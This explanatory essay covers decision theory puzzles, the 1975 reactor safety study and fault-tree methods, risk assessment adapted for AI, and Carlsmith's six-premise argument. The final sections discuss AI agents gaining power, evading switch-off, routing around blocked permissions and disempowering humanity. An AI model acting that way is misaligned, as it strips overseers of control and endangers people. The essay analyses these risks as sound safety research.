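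The theory also differs from both its rivals in a case Derek Parfit described. A driver finds someone dying in the desert and offers a lift for $1,000, to be paid on arrival in the city. She can't enforce the deal, but she detects lies with 99 percent accuracy. Once in the city, an evidential or causal decision theorist would have no reason to pay. The driver foresees this and drives away. A functional decision theorist would pay, and so gets the lift.

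The same reasoning has a stranger consequence if both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent and the predictor puts the million in the large box only for players who would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing the million. A functional decision theorist who sees the million still leaves the $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that players who would take both boxes almost always find the large one empty. That is true, but it is a reason to want to be the kind of player who leaves the $1,000, and their opponents can accept it without agreeing that a player who sees the million should do so.

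The main objection concerns the formula. A function's output for a given input is a mathematical fact. If the function outputs "one box", then supposing that it outputs "both" is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is something other than 7336. The agent must suppose this and work out what else would be different, and nobody has a satisfactory account of how to do that. Yudkowsky and Soares call this the theory's main drawback but consider it a technical problem. They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about unproved conjectures, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. The comparison helps only up to a point, because a mathematician doesn't yet know which of the two is impossible, whereas an agent may discover what its own function outputs while it is still comparing its options.

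### Whether a deliberating agent can predict itself

Probability theory defines P(S | A) as P(S and A) / P(A). The evidential formula therefore seems to need P(A), the probability that the agent will take an action it is still considering. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi, who wrote that "deliberation crowds out prediction", argued that an agent should have no such probability while it deliberates.

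This affects Newcomb's problem because "right 99 percent of the time" can mean two things. The $990,000 assumes that the predictor foresaw the choice of 99 percent of the players who take one box. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, starts instead from the chance that a player takes one box given that she predicted it. Getting from that to the figure in the calculation requires r, the probability that she predicted one box:

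P(she predicted one | player takes one) = 0.99r / (0.99r + 0.01(1 − r))

If the probability r that the predictor predicted one box is 0.5, a player who takes one box has a 0.99 probability of finding $1 million. If r is 0.01, that probability is 0.5, and the expected winnings from one box fall to $500,000. But r also determines how likely the player is to take one box. That probability is 0.99r + 0.01(1 − r), or 50 percent in the first case and about 2 percent in the second. A player who can't assign a probability to their own choice therefore can't assign a value to r either. Levi concludes that Newcomb's problem is not a proper decision problem.

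Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, points out that an agent could hold P(S | A) directly instead of calculating it from P(A). Levi accepts theories of this kind. If the 99 percent applies to players who make a given choice, the evidential calculation needs no other probabilities. A problem arises only if the agent also has probabilities of choices given predictions, because the two sets together determine P(A).

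### The betting argument

Levi's argument against assigning probabilities to one's own options depends largely on the assumption that an agent's probability for an event equals the price it considers fair for a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens.

Now let the ticket be about the agent's own act. Suppose that doing a is worth 10 to the agent and doing b is worth 6, and that someone offers a ticket that pays 1 if the agent does a, at a price of 0.95. The agent now has four options:

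| | Buys the ticket | Declines it |
|---|---|---|
| Does a | 10.05 | 10 |
| Does b | 5.05 | 6 |

Buying the ticket and doing a is the best option at any price below 1, so the fair price is 1. If the fair price is the agent's probability, the agent is certain to do a, and b is no longer an option. The same argument would apply to every inferior option, so rational agents would have only rational options, and a theory of rational choice would rule out nothing. Levi avoids this result by holding that the agent has no probabilities for its options.

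Spohn had a related argument, which Rabinowicz reconstructs with numbers. Suppose the agent would switch to action a for any net gain above 4. It will buy a ticket that costs 10 and pays 15, because the gain is 5, but not one that costs 4 and pays 6, because the gain is 2. The ratio of price to prize is two-thirds in both cases, so the agent has no single betting rate.

The arithmetic in both arguments is correct, but it shows only that the tickets are incentives. Unlike a bet on rain, which doesn't affect the weather, a bet on one's own act pays the bettor to perform it, so offering the bet changes the probability it was meant to measure. Rabinowicz concludes that betting rates don't measure probabilities in such cases, not that the probabilities don't exist. In his own paper, Levi makes the argument conditional on equating betting rates with probabilities.

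Rabinowicz also objects that an agent may be willing to buy the ticket and perform act a without being willing to buy the ticket. Similarly, a driver stuck behind a slow vehicle may be glad to swerve and accelerate, but would not accelerate if there were any doubt about the swerve. Levi replies that a deliberating agent controls both the purchase and the act, so there is no doubt. If Levi is right, the price of 1 reflects the agent's control over the act, not how likely the act seemed beforehand.

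Rabinowicz proposes a bet that might avoid the incentive. The agent agrees to a price for a ticket without knowing whether it will have to buy or sell. Buying would reward doing a and selling would penalise it, so an agent with no idea which it will have to do has no new reason to do a or to avoid it. If the agent judges deals by their worst expected result, it will agree only when the price divided by the prize equals its probability of doing a. Rabinowicz admits that such complete ignorance is rare in practice.

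Other people can predict the agent's choices without these difficulties. In *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, Liu and Price (2019) imagine a phone assistant that forecasts its owner's choices from past purchases and restaurant bookings. They use it to show that whether a deliberating agent can assign a probability to its own act depends partly on what counts as the agent and its beliefs.

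Spohn's simpler objection is that these probabilities are useless, since agents choose what they like best, however likely they were to choose it. Rabinowicz answers that a forecast can save an agent from wasting thought on options it will almost certainly reject. These probabilities can also explain why some decisions are unstable. In Death in Damascus, a man must choose between two cities and believes that Death is probably waiting in whichever one he will choose. As he leans towards Aleppo, he grows more confident that Death is there, and Damascus looks better. As he leans towards Damascus, the reverse happens. The probability of his act affects the causal calculation by changing his estimate of where Death is.

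Joyce agrees with Spohn that "I will probably do it, so I should" is always bad reasoning, and leaves P(A) out of the expected utility of A. But Joyce thinks deliberating partly involves becoming more confident about what one will decide, and that this confidence is self-fulfilling. The agent may therefore ignore earlier evidence about what it is likely to do. Joyce uses this freedom in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?* (2007) to argue that Newcomb problems are real decisions and count against evidential decision theory.

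Liu and Price consider the dispute mostly verbal. Joyce describes as a growing belief what the philosopher Frank Ramsey would have called a growing intention, and both allow the agent to treat its present choice as open. But Hájek warns in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016) that if rational people lost the probabilities of their own acts whenever they deliberated, the gaps would threaten the usual definition of conditional probability and the standard rule for updating beliefs. The betting argument is too weak to justify accepting these gaps. The more modest claim, that an act's probability should not count for or against it, is still defensible and is enough for most purposes.

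### The five-and-ten problem

A program with access to its own code might be able to prove what it will do. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) shows how this could lead it to a bad choice even in a trivial case.

A program designed to get as much money as possible can take either $5 or $10. It searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y". If it finds one in which x is larger than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. If the search is long enough, the program takes the $5, because it finds a proof of this statement, S: "If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0."

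1. Suppose S has a proof. The program finds it and takes the $5.
2. S is then true. The first half is true because the program gets $5. The second half is true because logic counts an "if" statement as true when its first part is false, and the program doesn't take the $10.
3. So if S is provable, S is true. The program can prove this much by examining its own code.
4. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, states that if a system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can prove S. The program therefore finds a proof of S and takes the $5.

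More thought doesn't help, because the program's choice makes the statement true. If a program instead uses conditional probabilities and is certain that it won't take the $10, the expected value of taking it is undefined, because the calculation gives 0/0.

An intervention gives the right answer. If we replace the rule for the program's choice with "take the $10" and leave the payment rule unchanged, the result is $10. But someone must first mark which part of the world is the choice, and Demski and Garrabrant consider this most of the difficulty. A program that is part of the world it reasons about is not given that marking.

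They also explain why some obvious repairs fail. Looking for the shortest proofs first works in the simple case, but in an equivalent world with more complicated code, the misleading proof can be the shortest. Adding uncertainty ensures that the probabilities are defined, but they can still be unreasonable. An agent might believe that it would turn right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, expect disaster from turning right, and so always turn left.

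Forcing the agent to try every action occasionally gives it real evidence, but only about what happens when it acts unpredictably. Suppose the agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its code. The agent might go unpunished for a single random theft, but the interviewer would reject it if its policy were to steal.

Demski and Garrabrant use the banknote example to show that nobody has a formal account of how to reason sensibly about an option one won't take, though people do this easily. They don't expect intelligent machines to have trouble with actual banknotes.

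### Two programs that compute the same digits

Suppose two computers on opposite sides of the world each print the millionth decimal digit of pi. For someone who doesn't know the digit, the probability that a given computer prints a 7 is 10 percent. The probability that both do is also 10 percent, not 1 percent, although neither computer influences the other.

The machines don't need a shared history to agree. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine that humans and aliens each discover arithmetic and build calculators that agree. Knowing about the technician's visits removed the earlier correlation, but knowing any history the calculators do share doesn't remove this one. An observer who knows exactly how both machines work but hasn't done the calculation can still learn one machine's output from the other's. A reasoner with unlimited computing power would already know the digit and find no correlation,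 since standard probability theory gives every mathematical truth a probability of 1.

A causal graph of machines that run the same calculation would need a node for the calculation's result, with an arrow to each machine's output. If the result is not yet known, the graph would have to give its possible values probabilities other than 0 or 1. It would also need a rule for what else changes if the node is set to a value the calculation does not produce. In Newcomb's problem, the shared calculation is the player's own decision, which the predictor has already worked out. Similarly, two robots with the same code and the same experiences share a calculation, and each can treat its choice as determining only its own action or both robots' actions.

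The Alignment Forum article *Newcomb's Problem* describes timeless decision theory, a forerunner of functional decision theory. Timeless decision theory adds a node to the causal graph for the output of the agent's own algorithm. Functional decision theory takes the graph as given and intervenes on that node. Experiments can often reveal the arrows between physical causes, but nobody has a comparable method for finding the arrows from a mathematical fact. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. They mention an evidential version that would condition on the mathematical statement instead of intervening on the node, but it would need probabilities conditional on false mathematical statements, which also lack a definition.

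Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, has the agent do whatever its earlier self would have committed to before seeing any evidence. Demski and Garrabrant find that it does well in problems like Newcomb's, but only if the earlier self could foresee every possible situation. They also discuss the idea that an agent fully controls its exact copies and has much less control over programs that resemble it. No one has worked out how quickly that control should decrease as the programs become less similar to the agent.

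## The 1975 reactor study and its event and fault trees

Two safety systems can fail together if they share a design, a power supply or a cable, just as two copies of a program make the same mistakes. Some of the fiercest arguments over the 1975 reactor study, the first detailed attempt to calculate the probability of a reactor accident, were about these shared failures.

A nuclear reactor's fuel keeps giving off heat after shutdown because its fission products are still decaying. If nothing carries the heat away, the fuel melts (a core melt) and may release large amounts of radioactivity. In 1957, a study for the US Atomic Energy Commission estimated that one such accident could kill 3,400 people. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the Commission polled experts and put the probability at around one in a million per reactor-year (one reactor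 operating for one year). It admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also called WASH-1400, attempted to calculate the rate of core melts. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed a team that spent three years and about $4 million on it. The team could not estimate the rate by counting core melts, because US commercial reactors of the relevant types had run for some 200 reactor-years without one. But pumps, valves and power supplies fail often enough for their failures to be counted, so the team described possible accidents as combinations of those failures.

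### From a broken pipe to a core melt

An event tree runs forward from an initial failure and branches at each system that could stop the accident, depending on whether that system works. The example below uses invented numbers.

A pipe carrying cooling water breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years. Electric power is unavailable in 1 of 1,000 such breaks. With power, the emergency cooling fails 1 time in 100, and without power it can't run at all. If the core melts, the containment building around the reactor may keep the radioactivity in. It fails 1 time in 10 with power and 1 time in 2 without, because the sprays that protect it need power too.

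| Power | Emergency cooling | Containment | Result | Cases per million reactor-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| works | works | not needed | fuel intact | 989 |
| works | fails | holds | core melt, small release | 9.0 |
| works | fails | fails | core melt, large release | 1.0 |
| fails | fails | holds | core melt, small release | 0.5 |
| fails | fails | fails | core melt, large release | 0.5 |

Each row is one scenario, and its frequency is the product of the probabilities along its path, each conditional on the events before it. Core melts total 11 per million reactor-years, and large releases total 1.5. Loss of power accounts for only one melt in eleven but a third of the large releases, so an engineer who wants to protect the public might start with the power supply.

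The event tree requires a probability that the emergency cooling fails, but a new design has no operating record from which to estimate it. A fault tree is used to calculate this probability by working backward from the failure to its possible causes. Suppose the cooling depends on one pump. The pump delivers no water if its motor fails (probability 0.006), if its control cable fails (0.003), or if both of its inlet valves stick shut (0.03 each). The valves are in parallel, so one open valve is enough.

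The diagram joins causes with two kinds of gate. An AND gate means that all the causes below it must occur, and an OR gate means that any one will do. If A and B are independent, then

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B)

When the probabilities are small, the last term is negligible, so the probability of an OR gate's output is roughly the sum of its inputs' probabilities. The pump's failure probability is therefore about 0.006 + 0.003 + (0.03 × 0.03) = 0.0099, or about 1 in 100, which is the figure in the event tree.

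Engineers summarise a fault tree by its minimal cut sets. A cut set is a list of failures that together cause the unwanted event, and it is minimal if removing any failure would leave too few to cause it. The pump's minimal cut sets are the motor alone, the cable alone, and the two valves together. The motor plus one valve is also a cut set, but not a minimal one, because the motor's failure is enough. According to lecture slides from the University of Nottingham, people can draw different fault trees for the same system. They can check whether two trees are equivalent by comparing their minimal cut sets. A minimal cut set with only one member also identifies a part with no backup.

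Rasmussen's team used event trees to define thousands of accident paths, and fault trees to estimate how often the systems along those paths would fail. The component data came from reactors where possible and otherwise from other industries or expert judgement.

### A fire in the cables

Suppose the plant has three of these pumps, and any one of them can cool the reactor. If they fail independently, the probability that all three fail is 0.01³, or one in a million. But suppose that the cables of all three run through one tray, and that there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that a fire has destroyed the tray when the pumps are needed. The total becomes

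0.000001 + 0.0001 = 0.000101

or about 1 in 10,000. The fire is a hundred times rarer than the failure of any single pump, yet it accounts for 99 percent of the cases in which all three fail. A fourth pump with its cable in the same tray would lower the total by only about 1 percent. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. In the fault tree, the fire is a minimal cut set with one member, and an analyst who treats the three cable failures as independent will miss it.

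Something close to this happened on 22 March 1975, seven months before the study came out. At the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, a worker checking for air leaks with a candle set fire to the sealing material around some cables. *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) describes it as the most serious accident at a US commercial light-water reactor up to then. The fire disabled several systems that were supposed to be independent, and it did more damage because the builders had broken the rules on keeping cables apart. Seven of the eleven valves that relieved pressure in the reactor failed early, and the other four failed after five and a half hours. The only water then came from a small pump meant for another purpose, which could not have kept up for long, but the staff repaired the valves in time.

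The study did not count fire among the important causes of accidents. In an appendix, Rasmussen's team estimated that the Browns Ferry fire, once started, had a 1 in 300 chance of leading to a core melt. Lewis and colleagues declined to endorse this figure or any alternative, because too little in the accident was random. The last four valves, for example, ran on compressed air and stopped when their shared supply ran out. The team had assumed that they could have failed at any moment, at a constant rate that averaged one failure per five and a half hours, which implies a 63 percent chance that they would have failed sooner than they did. By the same reasoning, a car that ran out of fuel after 250 miles on a full tank would have about a 15 percent chance of going 500 miles on the next.

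For some common causes, the team calculated a low failure probability by assuming complete independence and a high one by allowing for shared causes, then took the geometric mean, √(low × high). The best-known case concerned three neighbouring control rods, which shut the reactor down when they slide into the core. A single rod failed 1 time in 10,000, so the probability of all three failing independently was 10⁻¹². For the high figure, the team assumed that in 1 of every 100 failures of a single rod, all the rods would fail, which gave 10⁻⁶. The geometric mean was 10⁻⁹.

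Lewis and colleagues wrote, "The degree of arbitrariness in this procedure boggles the mind." The low figure was too low to be a useful bound, and there was no reason to think that the true value lay midway between the two figures on a logarithmic scale. Their ordinary average is about 500 times higher than that midpoint.

There was also some direct evidence about shutdown systems. During a test, the shutdown system of a US-designed reactor in Germany didn't work, the only such case in 659 reactor-years. Since operators tested these systems monthly, a fault would go unnoticed for about two weeks on average. The chance that a shutdown system was out of order when needed was therefore about 1/659 × 2/52, or 6 in 100,000, which is four to five times the study's estimate.

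### The estimate and the 1978 review

The Reactor Safety Study added up the probabilities of all the accident paths and estimated one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years. For the 100 reactors that the United States expected to have by about 1980, this meant a 1 in 200 chance of a melt each year. Most melts would kill nobody outside the plant. The team combined release sizes with weather and population data in 140,000 ways to find out how bad the others could be. It concluded that an accident would quickly kill 1,000 or more people once in 100 million reactor-years. The public summary compared this risk, for 100 reactors, with that of a meteorite striking a US population centre.

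The study estimated that its probabilities were uncertain by a factor of 5 in either direction, so the probability of core melt could be anywhere from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 4,000.

The physicist Harold Lewis chaired the review group that the regulator set up in 1977 after complaints from Congress. The group judged the method sound and wanted the regulator to use it more. It could not tell whether the core-melt estimate was too high or too low, but it was certain that the estimate's uncertainty range was too narrow.

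Lewis and colleagues found some errors that overstated the risk and others that understated it. The team had made almost no allowance for the staff's ability to improvise, which had saved the reactor at Browns Ferry, and it had often used the pessimistic assumptions that regulators prefer. But it had handled common causes badly and might have missed some accident paths. It had also studied only two reactors in detail and applied the results to 98 others without widening the range. One of the two had a device that cut the probability of a certain kind of melt by a factor of ten, and many of the other reactors didn't have it.

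The review defended the use of expert judgement because the experts had estimated the probabilities of individual steps, often ones they knew from experience, rather than the probability of a core melt as a whole. Handicappers who know horses can likewise set accurate odds on a race. The reviewers were more worried about events that nobody had experienced, such as the failure of the steel vessel that holds the core.

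One member of the group, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever justify high confidence in a probability far below the limit set by experience. In 1978 that limit was weak because the largest commercial reactors had run for only about 300 reactor-years without a core melt. Even if the true rate had been 1 in 1,000 reactor-years, there would have been a 74 percent chance of seeing none.

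The nuclear industry had commissioned its own reviews. Science Applications, Inc., in *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, argued that the study's average estimate was probably 12 times too high and could not be more than about 4 times too low. But it also found the error bars too narrow by a factor of 13. Both critics and defenders thought the study had overstated its precision, though they disagreed about the estimate itself.

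The Nuclear Regulatory Commission accepted the review group's findings on 18 January 1979. In a policy statement that its chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent to Congress, it withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary and no longer regarded the overall risk figure as reliable. In a later history, the commission conceded that the summary had presented the low probabilities with an assurance that "belied its underlying uncertainty". The policy statement still supported wider use of the method, and staff could use it to compare designs or rank accident paths if the data were good enough for the comparison. This was a reasonable compromise, since an error that affects two designs equally cancels out in a comparison.

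Ten weeks later, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The accident began with a loss of the water that normally carried heat away from the reactor. A relief valve then stuck open and let coolant escape, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. Rasmussen's team had ranked unplanned shutdowns, small leaks and human errors among the important contributors to risk, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that the regulator's research and rules didn't reflect this. The study had been a better guide to the kind of accident to expect than criticism of its arithmetic might suggest. The regulator later published the *Fault Tree Handbook* by Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981), which became a standard reference.

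### Fifty years of reactor accidents

Since 1975, five large power reactors have suffered core melts: one at Three Mile Island in 1979, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. The world's power reactors have accumulated roughly 20,000 reactor-years and those in the United States about 5,000. If the true rate were 1 in 20,000 and melts were independent, the probability of seeing at least as many as have happened would be:

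| What is counted | Expected | Observed | Probability of at least that many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melted cores in the United States | 0.25 | 1 | 22% |
| Melted cores worldwide | 1 | 5 | 0.4% |
| Accidents worldwide, with Fukushima as one | 1 | 3 | 8% |

The American record of one melt in 5,000 reactor-years is compatible with the estimate, but also with a wide range of other rates. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 900 per reactor-year.

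The worldwide record looks much worse for the study, but analysts disagree about whether the comparison is fair. Rasmussen's team estimated the risk for US water-cooled reactors of the early 1970s, and Chernobyl's reactor had a very different design. Excluding it leaves two accidents against an expectation of slightly less than one, which would be unremarkable. Others would include several smaller or experimental reactors whose fuel melted in the 1950s and 1960s, making the record worse.

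The 0.4 percent in the table depends heavily on whether Fukushima counts as one accident or three. It is calculated as if the three melts were independent, but one tsunami flooded the backup power for all three reactors. Ignoring this common-cause failure is the same mistake as multiplying the failure probabilities of three pumps that share a cable tray. Counting Fukushima as one accident is better for testing the estimate, but counting three is still right for predicting how many cores will melt.

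The reactors have also changed, partly because of the study. In one of the two reactors it analyzed, the largest contributor to the chance of a core melt was a problem with certain valves, which engineers had dealt with by 1978 in the reactors affected. Operators made further changes after each major accident. The Reactor Safety Study warned against applying its figure to the reactors of the year 2000, which it predicted would be safer. A low accident rate since 1975 would therefore not prove that the figure was right for the reactors of that time.

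The study usually reported medians, which some readers mistook for means. If the factor of 5 covers 90 percent of the distribution that the team assumed, the mean is about 1.6 times the median, and the expected number of core melts in American reactors rises from 0.25 to 0.4.

The simplest count, five melts in 20,000 reactor-years, gives a rate of 1 in 4,000, which is the top of the study's range. On balance, the record supports the 1978 verdict. It gives no reason to trust a range as narrow as a factor of 5, although it does not refute the central estimate for the reactors the team studied.

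### Causes missing from the tree

The Reactor Safety Study acknowledged that nobody could prove it had covered every accident path, but considered it unlikely that its systematic search had missed an important one. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 2012), a reprint of a 1978 paper, reports a psychological experiment that tested whether people notice what a fault tree leaves out. The results suggest that people too easily become confident that nothing important is missing.

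The tree showed reasons why a car might not start. It had six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief or vandalism) and a seventh for all other problems. Participants estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch. Other participants saw a tree with three of the six branches removed. Anyone who kept the missing causes in mind should have counted them under "all other problems".

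| Participants and missing branches | "All other", full tree | "All other" if people had noticed the gap | "All other", shortened tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students; no starting system, ignition or mischief | 8 | 47 | 14 |
| Students; no battery, fuel or other engine problems | 8 | 61 | 23 |
| Mechanics; no starting system, ignition or mischief | 6 | 44 | 22 |

The third column adds the estimates that people with the full tree gave to the missing branches. In the first row, those branches accounted for 39 failures in 100, but the students with the shortened tree added only 6 to the last category. Experienced mechanics did better but still overlooked more than half of what was missing. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people gave a cause more weight if the tree showed it as two separate branches. The person who draws a tree can therefore influence the estimates without hiding or misstating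 anything.

Later experiments reproduced the effect, but researchers disagreed about its explanation. In 1988, Laurette Dubé-Rioux and Edward Russo found the effect among managers in the hospitality industry. The same year, Edward Hirt and John Castellan argued that people might be assigning the missing causes to the remaining branches rather than forgetting them. An ignition fault, for instance, could reasonably go under "other engine problems". If so, a low figure for "all other" is partly due to how the branches are worded.

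Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tried to separate the explanations. They had people list causes of a fault to measure which ones came to mind, and sort causes into categories to measure how ambiguous the branches were. They also varied how believable the cover story was, in case participants trusted the experimenter's tree to be complete. They concluded that the main problem was availability, meaning that people underestimate causes that don't readily come to mind, and that ambiguous categories could add to it.

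The finding matters for the "other" category that Kaplan and Garrick recommended for unforeseen scenarios, because people who have just read a detailed list of causes tend to assign that category too low a probability. The estimators in the car study had far more experience with cars than anyone has with core melts. It would be safer to estimate "other" from past surprises, such as the share of real accidents that followed no path in an earlier tree.

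### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

Engineers call the whole method probabilistic risk assessment. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) turns it into a procedure and a workbook for AI developers, evaluators and regulators.

They argue that the original method doesn't transfer directly to AI. An engineer can divide a power grid into generators, lines and transformers, find the failure rate of each and combine the rates, but nobody can divide a neural network this way. Further training can also change how the network behaves. And unlike a pump, a capable AI agent may find a route to its objective that its designers never thought of, such as a way around a blocked permission.

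The procedure therefore starts from aspects of the system instead of its components. These include its capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, and its affordances, meaning what its surroundings allow it to do. Assessors go through a taxonomy of aspects and consider what harm each could lead to. This is meant to stop them from assessing only the risks that people already talk about.

The assessors then trace pathways in both directions. They might start with an agent that can find flaws in software and has internet access, and work forward to the systems it could disrupt, much as in an event tree. They might also start with a hospital that has lost its records and work backward to what an AI system would have had to do to cause the loss, much as in a fault tree. The pathways continue into society, where one failure can set off others, and a diagram of the AI system alone would not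 include these effects.

Assessors choose a probability band for each scenario, so they do not have to give a precise figure. A band is typically one order of magnitude wide, such as between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, and reference examples help them choose. They do the same for severity, and record their evidence and assumptions. Results from tests of the AI system can move an estimate to another band. The workbook combines the estimates into a report card.

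A band represents uncertainty better than a falsely precise figure, but bands widen quickly when probabilities are multiplied along a chain. If each of three links has a probability between 0.01 and 0.1, the product could be anywhere from one in a million to one in a thousand. It reaches those extremes only if all three estimates are wrong in the same direction. Independent errors would partly cancel, but the errors may well have a common cause, such as one assessor's optimism about the system.

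The taxonomy may help assessors find missing branches by making them look in places they would otherwise ignore. It could also make them overconfident about anything it omits, as the shortened car tree did. The reactor study could base most of its small probabilities on records of pumps and valves, but assessors of a new AI system have mainly test results, which may be a poor guide to its behavior outside the tests.

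### A limit divided among branches

A fault tree can also run from the top down, beginning with the largest probability that someone is willing to accept. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, include a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, for a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write its code. It splits a limit of 1 in 20,000 into two limits of 1 in 40,000:

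1/40,000 + 1/40,000 = 1/20,000

The limit happens to equal the reactor study's core-melt estimate, but in the safety case the 1 in 20,000 is a requirement, as are the two figures below it. Rasmussen's team estimated the probability by working up from failure data. Dividing a requirement provides no evidence that the system meets it. Evidence could show that the system exceeds the limit, but the limit itself is a decision about how much risk to accept, so it can be good or bad but not true or false.

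Such a probability budget is useful because each team can see from it what they have to demonstrate. The sum is valid even if the two failures share a cause, because the probability that at least one of them happens cannot exceed the sum of their probabilities. But the two branches must cover every route to the harm. If there is a third route, the system can meet both smaller limits and still exceed the overall one.

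Dividing a limit between two safeguards that must both fail is riskier, because their failures may share a cause. Two safeguards that each fail 1 time in 200 meet a limit of 1 in 40,000 if they fail independently, since 1/200 × 1/200 = 1/40,000. But if one in ten of each safeguard's failures has a cause that disables both, they fail together at least 1 time in 2,000, which is twenty times the limit.

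To be 95 percent confident that a failure rate is below 1 in 40,000, a tester needs about 120,000 independent trials with no failures, under conditions that match real use.

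## A six-step argument about power-seeking AI

The robotics company could in principle run 120,000 trials of its coding agent. If a harm can happen only once, no trials are possible, and a forecaster has to estimate the probability of each step by judgement. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) makes such estimates for the possibility that AI systems permanently take power from humanity.

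Joseph Carlsmith is a philosopher who then worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on risks from AI. His argument starts from the observation that power helps with almost any objective. An AI agent is more likely to complete its task if it has money, computers and access to other systems, and if nobody can switch it off. If its objectives differ from what its designers intended, it may therefore try to gain power over people who would stop it.

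### Six premises and their product

The argument has six premises about the period up to 2070. Each probability is conditional on all the premises above it.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI agents that make plans, understand what power over people would let them do, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy | 65% | 65% |
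| 2. There are strong incentives to build such agents | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Agents that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than agents that would do so but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed agents do seek power in unintended ways and cause more than $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 14% |
| 5. The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
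| 6. This is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

The calculation has the same form as for a path through a reactor's event tree, but the premises differ in kind more than events such as pump failures do. Only the fourth and fifth describe accidents. The second is about incentives, the third is about the difficulty of an engineering problem, and the sixth is partly a value judgement that no later event could settle.

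Carlsmith's 20 percent doubt about the second premise comes mainly from the possibility that collections of specialised programs, none of which plans on its own, could do most of the work. His 35 percent doubt about the fourth comes partly from expecting "warning shots", smaller failures that would alarm people before any failure cost $1 trillion. He considers the fifth premise less likely than the fourth because $1 trillion is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, far short of disempowering humanity.

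The 5 percent is therefore a forecast that already includes how Carlsmith expects companies and governments to react, not the probability of catastrophe under a particular policy. To estimate the effect of a ban on certain agents, someone would have to reassess the probability of each premise, assuming the ban is in place.

The result is very sensitive to the inputs. Six premises at 61 percent each give a product of 5 percent, six at 46 percent give 1 percent, and six at 86 percent give 40 percent. When Carlsmith entered his own low and high estimates, the result ranged from about 1 to 40 percent. Even his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

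By May 2022, Carlsmith had raised the estimate to more than 10 percent. In a later essay, he explains that his original numbers implied humanity had about a 92 percent chance of avoiding this catastrophe if such agents were built, since dividing the overall 5 percent by the 65 percent for the first premise gives about an 8 percent chance of catastrophe. When he imagined facing machines that outperformed people in science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more worried than that.

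The check was reasonable because a forecaster's conditional probabilities should match what they would believe if the condition came true. But it replaced one judgement with another. Carlsmith acknowledges that fear at close range can also mislead, as it does for someone with a phobia of flying, and says trusting his future reaction over his present one is a judgement call.

### Where the reviewers disagreed

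Open Philanthropy sent the draft to reviewers with a questionnaire, *Alignment report reviewer questions*. It asked only for "rough subjective probabilities" and acknowledged that the claims were imprecise. Carlsmith collected twelve reviewers' answers in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. Their overall estimates ranged from 0.00002 percent to more than 77 percent. The forecasting company Good Judgment later put the same questions to superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting contests, mostly on political and economic events.

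The table compares the superforecasters' medians with the answers of Carlsmith and five reviewers: Daniel Kokotajlo, Christian Tarsney, Leopold Aschenbrenner, Ben Garfinkel and David Thorstad. The numbered columns are the premises, and all figures are percentages.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Product | Stated overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 44 | 65 |
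| Carlsmith | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5 | 5 |
| Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Superforecasters | 80 | 90 | 58 | 25 | 5 | 40 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 | 0.00002 |

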